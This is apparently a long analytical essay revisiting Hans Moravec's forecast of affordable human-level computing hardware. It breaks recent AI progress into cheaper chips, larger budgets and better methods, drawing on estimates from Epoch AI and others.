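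An ordinary processor is much slower. The earlier estimate for a current laptop was about 73,000 MIPS, assuming that its processors do no more work per cycle than those of 2000. If they do five times as much, the estimate is 365,000 MIPS.

| | Target | RTX 5090 | Laptop processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations or instructions per second | 100 trillion | 105 trillion | 0.07–0.37 trillion |
| Shortfall in speed | | None | 270- to 1,400-fold |
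| Memory | 100 terabytes | 32 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
| Shortfall in memory | | 3,100-fold | 6,300-fold |

The forecast for speed therefore came true on time, though the count is somewhat generous. The card alone uses up the whole budget, leaving nothing for the rest of the computer. Programs seldom reach its peak speed, and one floating-point operation may do less than one instruction of a vision program. Graphics cards are still a fair test of Moravec's calculation for the retina, because detecting edges in a million patches of an image is parallel work, which they do well. Whether they are a fair test for the rest of the brain depends on how much of its work can run in parallel.

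Moravec did not expect graphics hardware to matter as much as it did. In the 1998 commentary, the systems architect Dan Clemmensen questioned the assumption that the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer and suggested adding reprogrammable chips that could do specialised work, as Deep Blue's chess chips did. Moravec agreed that special hardware sometimes helped and gave the graphics hardware in personal computers as an example, but thought that "even there the advantage may be fleeting". Instead, the advantage grew. From 1990 to the launch of the RTX 5090, the speed of a cheap machine doubled about every 16 months with graphics cards included and about every two years without them.

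The forecast for memory was the one that clearly failed. At the average DRAM price of $1.90 per gigabit in the third quarter of 2026, 100 terabytes would cost $1.5 million. Even at the 20 to 30 cents per gigabit that prices fell to after 2018, it would have cost $160,000 to $240,000. In 2026, $2,000 bought about 130 gigabytes. If memory per dollar resumes its average growth since 1985 of 36% a year, 100 terabytes will cost $2,000 in about 2048.

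Moravec missed this partly because he followed a single price curve and assumed that memory would stay in a constant ratio to processing speed. He also expected memory chips with "tens of billions of bits" within about a decade. If he meant DRAM, that forecast was as over-optimistic as the industry's own projections.

However, the memory target may have been too high. The 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA 3 takes up 140 gigabytes, about one seven-hundredth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. The model is not the equal of a person, but it does much of what Moravec expected to need human-scale hardware. If later programs can match people with a few terabytes, the memory shortfall will matter much less than the comparison suggests.

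### Does enough hardware mean human-level AI?

Moravec's argument depended on both his hardware forecast and his belief that the performance of AI programs improves at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers. He thought AI had stalled for decades because this hardware was too slow.

Hanson asked whether this meant that a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which 1,000 researchers each have a $100,000 computer that runs at 100 MIPS in the first year, and the cost of computing halves every year. Their computers reach 100 million MIPS in year 20. If the funder keeps only 125 researchers and divides the equipment among them, each computer is eight times as fast and reaches that speed in year 17. With ten researchers, it happens in year 14. But Moravec doubted that ten people could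 do enough trial and error in that time.

Moravec conceded much of Hanson's point with this answer, because it makes the date depend on how many discoveries are still needed as well as on hardware. Hanson replied that the model would need to include how success in experiments depends on researchers and computing power. Otherwise, he argued, if adding people never caused problems, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

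Hanson also questioned Moravec's evidence. Chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition had improved with faster computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought hardware limited progress there. They had chosen problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, so progress in the fields they avoided is weak evidence about progress on those problems. Moravec replied that these researchers had underestimated how much unconscious processing human thought requires, though he admitted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got 100 trillion operations per second each.

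Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of AI, made a more general objection. The date of human-level AI, argued Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available over time
- how quickly researchers learn about intelligence and algorithms
- how much computing power human-level AI would need at each level of knowledge

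A forecaster can extrapolate the first from a graph. The second is much harder to measure, and about the third "we know almost nothing". We can't get the missing number from the brain, because engineers who knew enough could build an equally capable mind with fewer operations than the brain uses, and those who didn't might fail even with far more. Neurons work slowly and in parallel, for example, whereas a chip can do billions of steps one after another. A chip can imitate parallel steps by doing them in sequence, but extra parallel hardware can't always speed up a task whose steps must follow each other.

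Yudkowsky's argument was fairer than his example, an imaginary conversation in which Moravec predicts human-level AI for about 2010. Commenters on the essay objected that *Mind Children* says something else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano quoted the book's two hardware dates, before 2010 for a supercomputer and 2030 for a personal computer, and read it as expecting AI somewhere between them. Others pointed to a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028. The writer Gwern Branwen noted that the 1998 article treats cheap hardware as a precondition and does not say how long the software would take.

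Correcting the date doesn't answer the objection about the three factors. The best reply came from Carl Shulman, another commenter, who argued that computing power deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. It has grown by many powers of ten, while the human labour devoted to AI has grown by only a few. This justifies including hardware in a forecast, but it doesn't justify using the brain to estimate how much hardware is enough.

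Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to handle the uncertainty by using several targets. Her 2020 report estimates how much computation it would take to train a suitable model, not just to run one. Its targets include the computation a human brain does while growing up, the computation needed to train a neural network as large as the brain, and the computation done over the whole of evolution. The report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

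A rough calculation with figures already given shows why this distinction matters. A brain working at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second does about 10²³ operations in its first 30 years. Training Chinchilla took six times as many, so AI training had passed this first target by 2022. A network with one weight for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, trained on 20 tokens per weight, would need 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, about 13 million times the first target. At Epoch's rate of 49% a year, computation per dollar would take 41 years to grow that much.

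Moravec accounted for training. He expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and to copy the results into large numbers of machines. AI companies now similarly train a model once and then run many copies. But he didn't estimate how long the training would take, and his supercomputer was modest by later standards. At 1,000 times the brain's speed, it would do about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, half as many as it took to train the 70-billion-weight LLaMA 3.

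He was also wrong about who would pay for such machines. In 1998 he saw no reason to use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he expected AI to wait for cheap hardware. He told another commenter that he preferred to wait because computing power grows exponentially with time but only in proportion to money spent. Chip designers spent $52 billion on the components of AI chips in 2025. With budgets that large, developers could use more computation than the price of a single $1,000 machine would suggest.

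### The failed warnings about chip progress

Moravec knew that his forecast needed prices to fall for another three decades, and that experts often predicted the fall would end. In the mid-1970s, when the smallest features on a chip were about 3 micrometres wide, engineers warned that feature sizes were approaching the wavelength of the light used to print them. They also warned that chips would overheat and that radiation would corrupt small memory cells. Manufacturers then switched to shorter wavelengths, lowered voltages and found better materials. Moravec wrote that many of the solutions had existed in laboratories for years, but engineers working on existing processes had barely noticed them.

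A second wave of warnings came in 1996. Features were approaching 0.1 micrometres, electrons would soon leak through the tiny transistors, and a new factory cost nearly $1 billion. Moravec thought these warnings would prove wrong too, and he was partly right, since manufacturers kept shrinking transistors for decades. But some of the problems were real, and manufacturers did not solve all of them. Voltages could not keep falling, and new factories became many times as expensive.

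According to a related argument, a new technology takes over whenever an old one reaches its limits. Bostrom noted that progress had continued from relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and saw no reason why flat silicon chips should be the last step. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on this pattern and expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to come next. Moravec suggested a switch that works by the interference of electron waves, and thought it would start to take over chips in about a decade.

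No such successor has arrived. Chips still use silicon transistors, and graphics cards are fast largely because they run many transistors in parallel. Some less radical ideas on Bostrom's list of possible improvements did succeed, such as printing with extreme ultraviolet light, which manufacturers now use for their most advanced chips. This history supports Moravec's claim that laboratories often have the next improvement ready, but a handful of past transitions can't show that there will always be another. Bostrom thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 15 years, and that forecasters looking further ahead should examine what is physically possible.

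The trend also became much harder to sustain. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. An earlier version of their work estimated that research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8% a year, according to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017). At that rate, research effort has to double about every ten years to keep progress at the same pace.

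A commentary on the earlier version, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, objected that a steady exponential is a strange standard. After 25 doublings, chips were more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so each further doubling was a much larger step than the first and understandably took more people. This is a good objection to the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but the problem for forecasting remains. The smooth curve that Moravec extrapolated came partly from a growing industry hiring more and more researchers, and a graph of prices alone does not show whether that hiring can continue. Bostrom had warned in 1998 that progress could slow when research funding levelled off, "as it sooner or later will".

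### How quickly do forecasting errors grow?

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how far ahead a cost trend can be trusted, using data on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each forecast, they started from a past date, calculated the average price change over the previous five years and extended it for up to 20 years. They then compared more than 6,000 of these forecasts with actual prices.

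Their model treats the price as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the price changes by an average amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. A shock is permanent, so the next year's change starts from wherever the price ended up. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes, the variance of the error after τ years is approximately

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

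The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from errors in the estimated trend. For transistors, μ is −0.50, so the price falls 39% a year, and K is 0.24. For a forecast ten years ahead based on 37 yearly changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/37 = 12.7. Its square root times 0.24 is 0.86, so a typical error is a factor of e^0.86, or 2.4.

The actual errors were larger, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this, which brought the model into line with the data. The table applies the corrected formula to their figures for transistors and DRAM. The ranges cover two standard deviations either way, or about 95% of the outcomes the model predicts.

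| Years ahead | Transistors: times cheaper | Range | DRAM: times cheaper | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 2.7 to 55 | 9.5 | 0.9 to 100 |
| 10 | 150 | 15 to 1,500 | 90 | 2.3 to 3,500 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 590 to 820,000 | 8,100 | 25 to 2.6 million |

DRAM has a slightly slower trend but much larger shocks, so even a price rise over five years is within its forecast range. But from the 2018 price peak, the model would have predicted that memory would become 37 times cheaper by 2026, with a range of 1.5 to 900. Memory instead became almost twice as expensive. The two prices cover different mixes of products, but that can't explain so large a miss. A shock of this size is possible under the model, but it is more likely that the underlying trend had slowed, which the formula does not allow for. Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than forecast at long horizons, although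 they had less data there. They also left out 13 technologies whose prices had not fallen significantly, so their results apply only when a technology is already improving.

The uncertainty looks smaller when expressed in years. If a 20-year forecast of transistor prices is off by a factor of 37, the edge of the range in the table, the error equals about seven years of progress at the average rate. Estimates of the brain's speed run from Moravec's 10¹³ operations per second in the mid-1980s to Bostrom's upper limit of 10¹⁷. At the same rate of progress, that difference equals 18 years, and the 13-million-fold difference between the two training targets equals 33. A forecaster trying to date human-level AI would therefore gain more from knowing how much computation it needs than from knowing exactly what computation will cost.

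## How much of AI progress comes from cheaper computation?

Moravec based his forecast on the claim that AI stood still from 1960 to 1990 because researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with, and that it began to advance once they had more. If he was right, much of AI's progress came from cheaper computation. But researchers can also get more computation by spending more money, and they can get better results from the same computation by improving their methods.

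### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec estimated that general computer power grew 100,000-fold in those thirty years. But AI laboratories kept replacing their machines with cheaper ones of about the same speed.

| Period | Typical computer for AI research | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | Similar to a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
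| 1970s | PDP-10 | About $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

The PDP-10's price comes from *Robot Predictions Evolution* and the other figures from Moravec's 1998 article. In *The big freeze*, Moravec (1998) attributed the pattern to a shrinking budget spread over a growing number of computers. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine was so cheap that there was no need for a cheaper one, and further improvements increased speed instead. AI programs typically had 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

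Moravec credited this extra power with the successes of the 1990s, such as programs that recognised speech and robots that drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, which works out to nearly five years at 1 MIPS.

Computer chess is a rough comparison group for the rest of AI. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the stall, and the programs improved steadily from beginner's level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in how many move sequences the machines could explore. But chess benefits unusually from faster search, so its progress doesn't show that the rest of AI would have done as well with the same machines.

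The stall was also less complete than the table suggests, because the table lists each machine's speed rather than each user's share of it. Many people shared a PDP-10, while a Sun-3 had one user. The computing power available to each researcher must therefore have risen in the 1980s, before the successes Moravec describes.

### Could AI researchers have bought faster machines?

The price of 1 MIPS fell more than a thousandfold during the stall, but by Moravec's own account AI hardly benefited. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) notes that the weapons laboratories repeatedly upgraded to new supercomputers while AI researchers made do with old hardware.

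Hanson asked whether the pace of AI progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one that any AI researcher could use. If it was the fastest, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had more than 1 MIPS. Hanson thought some had used Connection Machines, parallel computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

Moravec replied that AI never had the money for a supercomputer, and that even the few million dollars spent on the field over decades would not have bought a serious one. That is hard to reconcile with his own account, in which laboratories in the 1960s bought single machines for a few million dollars. His reply about the Connection Machine is more convincing, because he had used one. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on 4,096 of its processors. The processors spent so much time exchanging data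 that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

Moravec first objected that concentrating computers on a few researchers would cause a political backlash. Giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would put them about seven years ahead, but he expected the backlash to cut funding by 90%. Hanson answered that each remaining site would still have ten times as much money as before. Moravec then defended a weaker claim, that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under the circumstances of the time.

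Another commenter, Wlodzislaw Duch, pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines that could make huge numbers of logical inferences per second but produced little. He thought AI needed the right structure as well as speed. Given Hanson's and Duch's objections, a more modest version of Moravec's thesis is reasonable. Both funding decisions and prices limited the computation available to researchers, and this held AI back. Cheaper computation helped only when researchers used the savings to run larger programs.

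### Sutton's bitter lesson

Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use ever more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He thought the ultimate reason was the "continued exponentially falling cost per unit of computation".

Sutton's argument starts from the length of a research project. Over a few years, a researcher's computing power hardly changes, so building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to get better results. Over a somewhat longer period, far more computation becomes available, but the built-in knowledge makes programs too complicated to use it well. He names two methods that can use almost unlimited computation: search, which examines many possibilities, and learning.

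He gives four examples. Chess programs that searched deeply beat those modelled on human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and other features.

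All four are areas where more computation eventually worked, and Sutton did not look for areas where it had failed. Researchers also had to invent the winning methods, as he acknowledges when he writes that "a means was found" to use the computation. Sutton criticises researchers for working as if the available computation were constant, but according to Moravec, it was constant for thirty years. Moravec observed that carefully hand-written programs gave the best results at 1 MIPS, so researchers who relied on human knowledge may have chosen sensibly for the machines they had.

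Sutton's argument also depends on the extra computation coming mainly from lower prices, as it did in chess. The first full chess program ran in 1958 on an IBM 704, which cost about as much as a 1990s supercomputer. Even if Deep Blue cost ten times as much, higher spending would account for only a factor of ten in the ten-million-fold growth of the search. The recent growth in computation for AI training has not come mainly from lower prices.

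### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. Compute per dollar must therefore have grown by a factor of 5 ÷ 3.5, or about 1.43 a year. Because these factors multiply, we need logarithms to turn them into shares:

log 5 = log 3.5 + log 1.43

0.70 = 0.54 + 0.16

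Cheaper computation accounts for 0.155 of the 0.699, or 22%, and higher spending accounts for the other 78%. If we instead use Epoch's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, cheaper computation's share is 25%. Training compute grew about 10,000-fold over the whole period. With the 22% share, higher spending accounts for a factor of about 1,300 and cheaper computation for a factor of about 8.

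The 22% is sensitive to small errors because it comes from subtracting one large trend from another. If costs had grown threefold a year instead of 3.5-fold, the share would be 32%, and at fourfold it would be 14%. The two series also cover different sets of models, and the more expensive models in one may be missing from the other.

Longer training runs can make computation look cheaper than it is. If the cost of a run includes the full purchase price of the chips, a run that lasts twice as long appears to get twice as much compute per dollar, even though computation has not become cheaper. If the cost includes only the hours the run uses the chips, compute and cost both double. The chip-based estimate avoids this problem, but it covers only 2023 to 2025 and uses peak speeds. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and give similar answers, a share of a fifth to a quarter is a reasonable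 estimate.

### Adding better methods

Researchers measure progress in methods by how much computation it saves. If a new method matches an old one with a third of the training compute, it has the same effect as tripling the compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated these savings from data on hundreds of models. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), they found a 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, or 2.83-fold a year.

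Later estimates vary enormously. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews studies of initial training whose error bars run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He guesses tenfold a year when the later stages of training are included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Some studies track the least compute that has reached a given level of performance, but each trend then depends on a handful of models. Others fit an equation to all the models, and the result depends on which equation they use.

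Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with more compute may also have better methods, in which case the study's equation may not separate the effects of the two. Ho accepts that true progress could be up to nine times slower than his study found.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by training small models with older and newer components. Most individual changes saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold at small scale. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads tokens one at a time, while Transformers, the basis of today's language models, can compare all the tokens in a text at once.

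The advantage of Transformers grew with scale. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss, the measure of prediction errors, falls as a/Cᵖ for LSTMs and b/C^q for Transformers, where C is training compute. If q is larger than p, matching a Transformer trained with compute C takes an LSTM

(a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

times as much. The ratio rises with C, even if nobody invents anything new. In the experiments it was 7.9 at an avoidable loss of 3.4 and 29 at the lower loss of 2.5, which takes more compute to reach.

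Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the size of 2023 models. At that size, switching to Transformers cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352, dividing compute better between weights and training text cuts it by a further 3.7, and all other changes cut it by 2.6. Together, these reduce compute about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two account for 88% of the gain, measured in logarithms, and both save more at larger scale.

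This was a very long extrapolation, though. The largest model tested had 29 million weights, and the largest LSTM runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 compute level. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers but much less time on LSTMs, so LSTMs might do better with more tuning. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that methods improve at a steady rate regardless of how much compute researchers use.

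Some of the progress comes from better training text. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* objects to calling all progress that compute can't explain "algorithmic". In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the contributions of text and model design by combining designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better text reduced the compute required 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, the newest text and design reduced it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two gains. The models were small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large ones. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible without breakdowns, which their measure doesn't capture.

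The table combines four of these estimates with Epoch's figures for compute and cost. Each row divides the yearly growth in effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from methods and data, into shares calculated from logarithms.

| Estimate of progress in methods and data | Cheaper computation | Higher spending | Methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han: 1.57-fold a year | 17% | 61% | 22% |
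| Gundlach and colleagues: 2.1-fold | 15% | 53% | 32% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024: 2.83-fold | 13% | 47% | 39% |
| Ho's later guess: 10-fold | 9% | 32% | 59% |

Cheaper computation has the smallest share in every row. Counting the gains that depend on scale as a result of scaling raises that share only a little. In the second row, attributing 88% of the gain from methods to compute raises the share of cheaper computation from 15% to 21%. That attribution is generous to compute, because those gains also required the invention of the Transformer.

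### The falling price of a test score

Cheaper hardware also affects the cost of using a trained model. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the price of a given level of performance fell between April 2024 and November 2025. To calculate the price of running a test from Epoch AI, they multiplied the number of tokens each model used on it by the lowest available token price, taken from archived copies of the website Artificial Analysis. Token prices alone don't capture this cost, because a model that writes long chains of reasoning can be expensive even if each token is cheap.

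They then fitted the equation

log(price of test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(s/(1 − s)) + β₂ × time

where s is the share of questions the model answered correctly. The second term accounts for differences in performance, so β₂ gives the yearly price change at the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that was both worse and more expensive than an earlier one.

| Test | Yearly price fall | 90% range | Yearly fall, open models only |
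|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 4.6-fold |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | Too few models |

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The open models therefore help separate technical progress from falling profit margins. To remove the effect of hardware, the study assumes that computation at a fixed level of performance became 30% cheaper each year, a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. Dividing 4.6 and 4.7 by 1.43 gives about 3.2 and 3.3, the study's estimates of yearly progress in methods.

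On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 21% of the price fall on GPQA-Diamond and 15% on AIME, close to its share in training. However, the hardware figure is a long-run trend in purchase prices, and companies that run models may rent hardware at prices that move differently. The choice of models affects the estimate more. When every open model is included, the price of a given GPQA-Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, less than the assumed fall in hardware prices, which would leave no gain to attribute to better methods. The authors think this is because many developers were pursuing other goals, such as faster answers, but the result still makes the threefold estimate less secure than its agreement across two tests suggests.

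Despite these savings, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because each new best model was larger or generated more reasoning. Among the models in the main GPQA-Diamond estimate, progress at a fixed price was only about half as fast as progress overall, so much of the improvement came from spending more, as it did in training.

### Why the percentages understate cheap hardware

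The calculations treat spending and prices as separate causes, but lower prices can lead to more spending. The price elasticity of demand measures how strongly the quantity people buy responds to price. At an elasticity of one, buyers respond to a 1% price cut by buying 1% more, so their total spending stays the same. If the elasticity of demand for training compute is two, the yearly 1.43-fold fall in its price would roughly double the amount that developers buy. Cheaper computation would then account for 44% of the growth in compute, not 22%. It would account for all of the growth only at an elasticity of 4.5, which is implausibly high. The true share probably lies between 22% and 100%, but the growth rates alone aren't enough to determine where.

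Cheap computation also lets researchers find better methods. The 49 training runs in the main grid of Patel and Han's experiment took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. A single H100 at 40% of its peak speed could do them in four and a half days, for about $220 at a hypothetical rent of $2 an hour. Moravec's 500-MIPS computer of 1998 would have needed about 10,000 years. Whatever researchers learn from such experiments counts entirely as progress in methods in the percentages. Small experiments can mislead, because a design that improves with scale may look unremarkable in them. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such designs harder to discover as well as to use.

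Sometimes a better method needs faster hardware before anyone can use it. In the 1980s, Moravec's laboratory built two-dimensional maps for robots. Three-dimensional maps were a thousand times as detailed and seemed out of reach until 1992, when the group found ways to compute them with a hundredth of the work. But the program still needed 1,000 MIPS to keep up with a slowly moving robot, and personal computers reached that speed only around 2000. On a logarithmic scale, the better method closed two-thirds of the thousandfold gap, but it was of little practical use without the faster hardware.

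The amount of computation available also influences which methods researchers try. Moravec gives the example of programs that read printed text. At 10 MIPS, good ones relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, some programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and later ones learned everything that way. This supports Sutton's argument better than his own examples do, because it connects the change of method to a particular increase in speed.

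Finally, a model may need little training compute because it learns from another model that needed much more. Developers trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to imitate the larger BERT. According to Ho's review, it kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, and this omission makes the result look like a thirtyfold improvement in methods.

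### Does investment come first?

Demand for AI can also drive growth in hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, so cheaper chips can account for only about 3% of that growth (calculated from these two rates on a log scale). Buyers wanted more computation because they had seen what the models could do. They kept buying in 2026 while rental and memory prices rose, which is also hard to explain if low prices were the main attraction.

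Investment also affects how quickly hardware improves. Most of the gains that Dally counted in Nvidia's chips came from narrower number formats and instructions suited to neural networks. A chipmaker has little reason to develop these features unless it expects AI developers to buy the chips. Moravec foresaw a similar role for investment in 1998, when he hoped that a market for useful robots would bring in far more money than any government programme, though the money that came was mostly for language models.

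On this view, the stall ended for good when AI became worth paying for, and hardware became cheaper partly as a result. This fits the years since 2022 well. Since 2024, however, growth in the computing power sold has slowed to 2.5-fold a year. If performance per dollar keeps rising at 49% a year, these rates imply that cheaper chips account for about 44% of that slower growth. The relative importance of prices and spending therefore depends heavily on the years measured.

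The answer also depends on whether the question is about recent growth or about how AI became affordable in the first place. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations. In 1990, a personal computer that ran at 1 MIPS cost $1,000. Counting each operation as one instruction, training Chinchilla in a year would have taken 19 billion of these computers, costing $19 trillion, which no investor could have paid. About 47 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do it in the same time, and they would cost $1.2 million at 2025 prices, excluding servers and electricity.

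## Would AI progress slow if computation stopped getting cheaper?

AI developers could make progress for a while even if the price of computation never fell again, because they could still spend more and find better methods. How long this would last depends on when spending reaches a limit and on whether better methods need more computation.

### Three cases

Suppose that spending on the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, compute per dollar 1.4-fold, and the savings from better methods threefold. These are round numbers close to the estimates in the previous section. Effective compute then grows by a factor of

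3.5 × 1.4 × 3 = 14.7 a year

The factor of 1.4 becomes 1 if price-performance stops improving, and the factor of 3.5 becomes 1 if spending stops growing. The last column of the table compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale, because test scores tend to rise by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

| | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to grow tenfold | Speed compared with the first case |
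|---|---|---|---|
| All three continue | 14.7-fold | 10 months | 100% |
| Price-performance stalls | 10.5-fold | 12 months | 87% |
| Spending stalls | 4.2-fold | 19 months | 53% |
| Both stall | 3-fold | 25 months | 41% |

In the short run, a stall in spending would slow the growth of compute far more than a stall in prices. But spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $150 billion in four years, and in a little over nine years it would cost more than the world produces in a year. Once spending reaches a ceiling, cheaper hardware is the only lasting source of growth in compute. If the compute a dollar buys grows 1.4-fold a year, a fixed budget buys 29 times as much after ten years, but none of that growth happens if prices have stalled too.

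The ceiling would affect companies that own their chips later than those that rent, because owners keep the chips they bought in earlier years. A company that has tripled its stock of chips every year bought two-thirds of them in the last year. If it keeps buying the same number at the same price, its stock grows by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third, assuming few chips wear out.

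### If better methods need more computation

The three factors aren't independent, although the table treats them as if they were. Some developers would spend less if computation stopped getting cheaper. If the elasticity of demand were two, for example, compute would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 4.9-fold.

The link between compute and methods matters more. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that researchers find better methods mainly by running experiments. If A is the quality of methods and E the compute used for experiments, then

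dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, which is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run methods grow λ/β times as fast as compute, in percentage terms. If compute stops growing, progress in methods gradually fades.

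Under this assumption, if computation stops getting cheaper, progress slows to 79% of its speed in the first case instead of 87%. If spending stops growing, it slows to 21% instead of 53% (arithmetic). If both happen, growth eventually falls towards zero.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an even stronger dependence, based on Gundlach and colleagues' finding that many improvements work best at large scale. In their extreme case, capability is

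C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving A further, to 1,000, does nothing until the developer gets more compute. Nobody thinks that real methods are this dependent on scale, but the example shows how a stock of good ideas could be useless without the hardware to apply them.

### How long can training runs outgrow the supply of chips?

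The largest training runs are also growing faster than chip production. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips produced grows 2.5-fold. The largest runs' share of the supply therefore doubles every year, unless developers train for longer. If the largest run now uses a share x of the world's AI chips, then at that rate the largest run would need all of them in log₂(1/x) years.

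If prices stopped falling and spending on chips kept growing at the same rate, supply would grow only 1.68-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49), and the largest runs' share of it would triple every year instead of doubling. The table shows how long the growth could last from several assumed starting shares.

| Share of the world's AI chips now | Years until a run needs a quarter of them | Years until it needs all of them | Years until it needs all, if prices stall |
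|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 7.6 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| 3% | 3.1 | 5.1 | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

A starting share of 3% is roughly the most that a run at a single site could use in late 2026. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If that tripled during 2026, a run that filled Colossus 2 would use 3% of the total.

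Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) applies the same reasoning to whole companies. It estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The total was probably under half even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing what people see on social media. Epoch considers these figures more tentative than its usual data.

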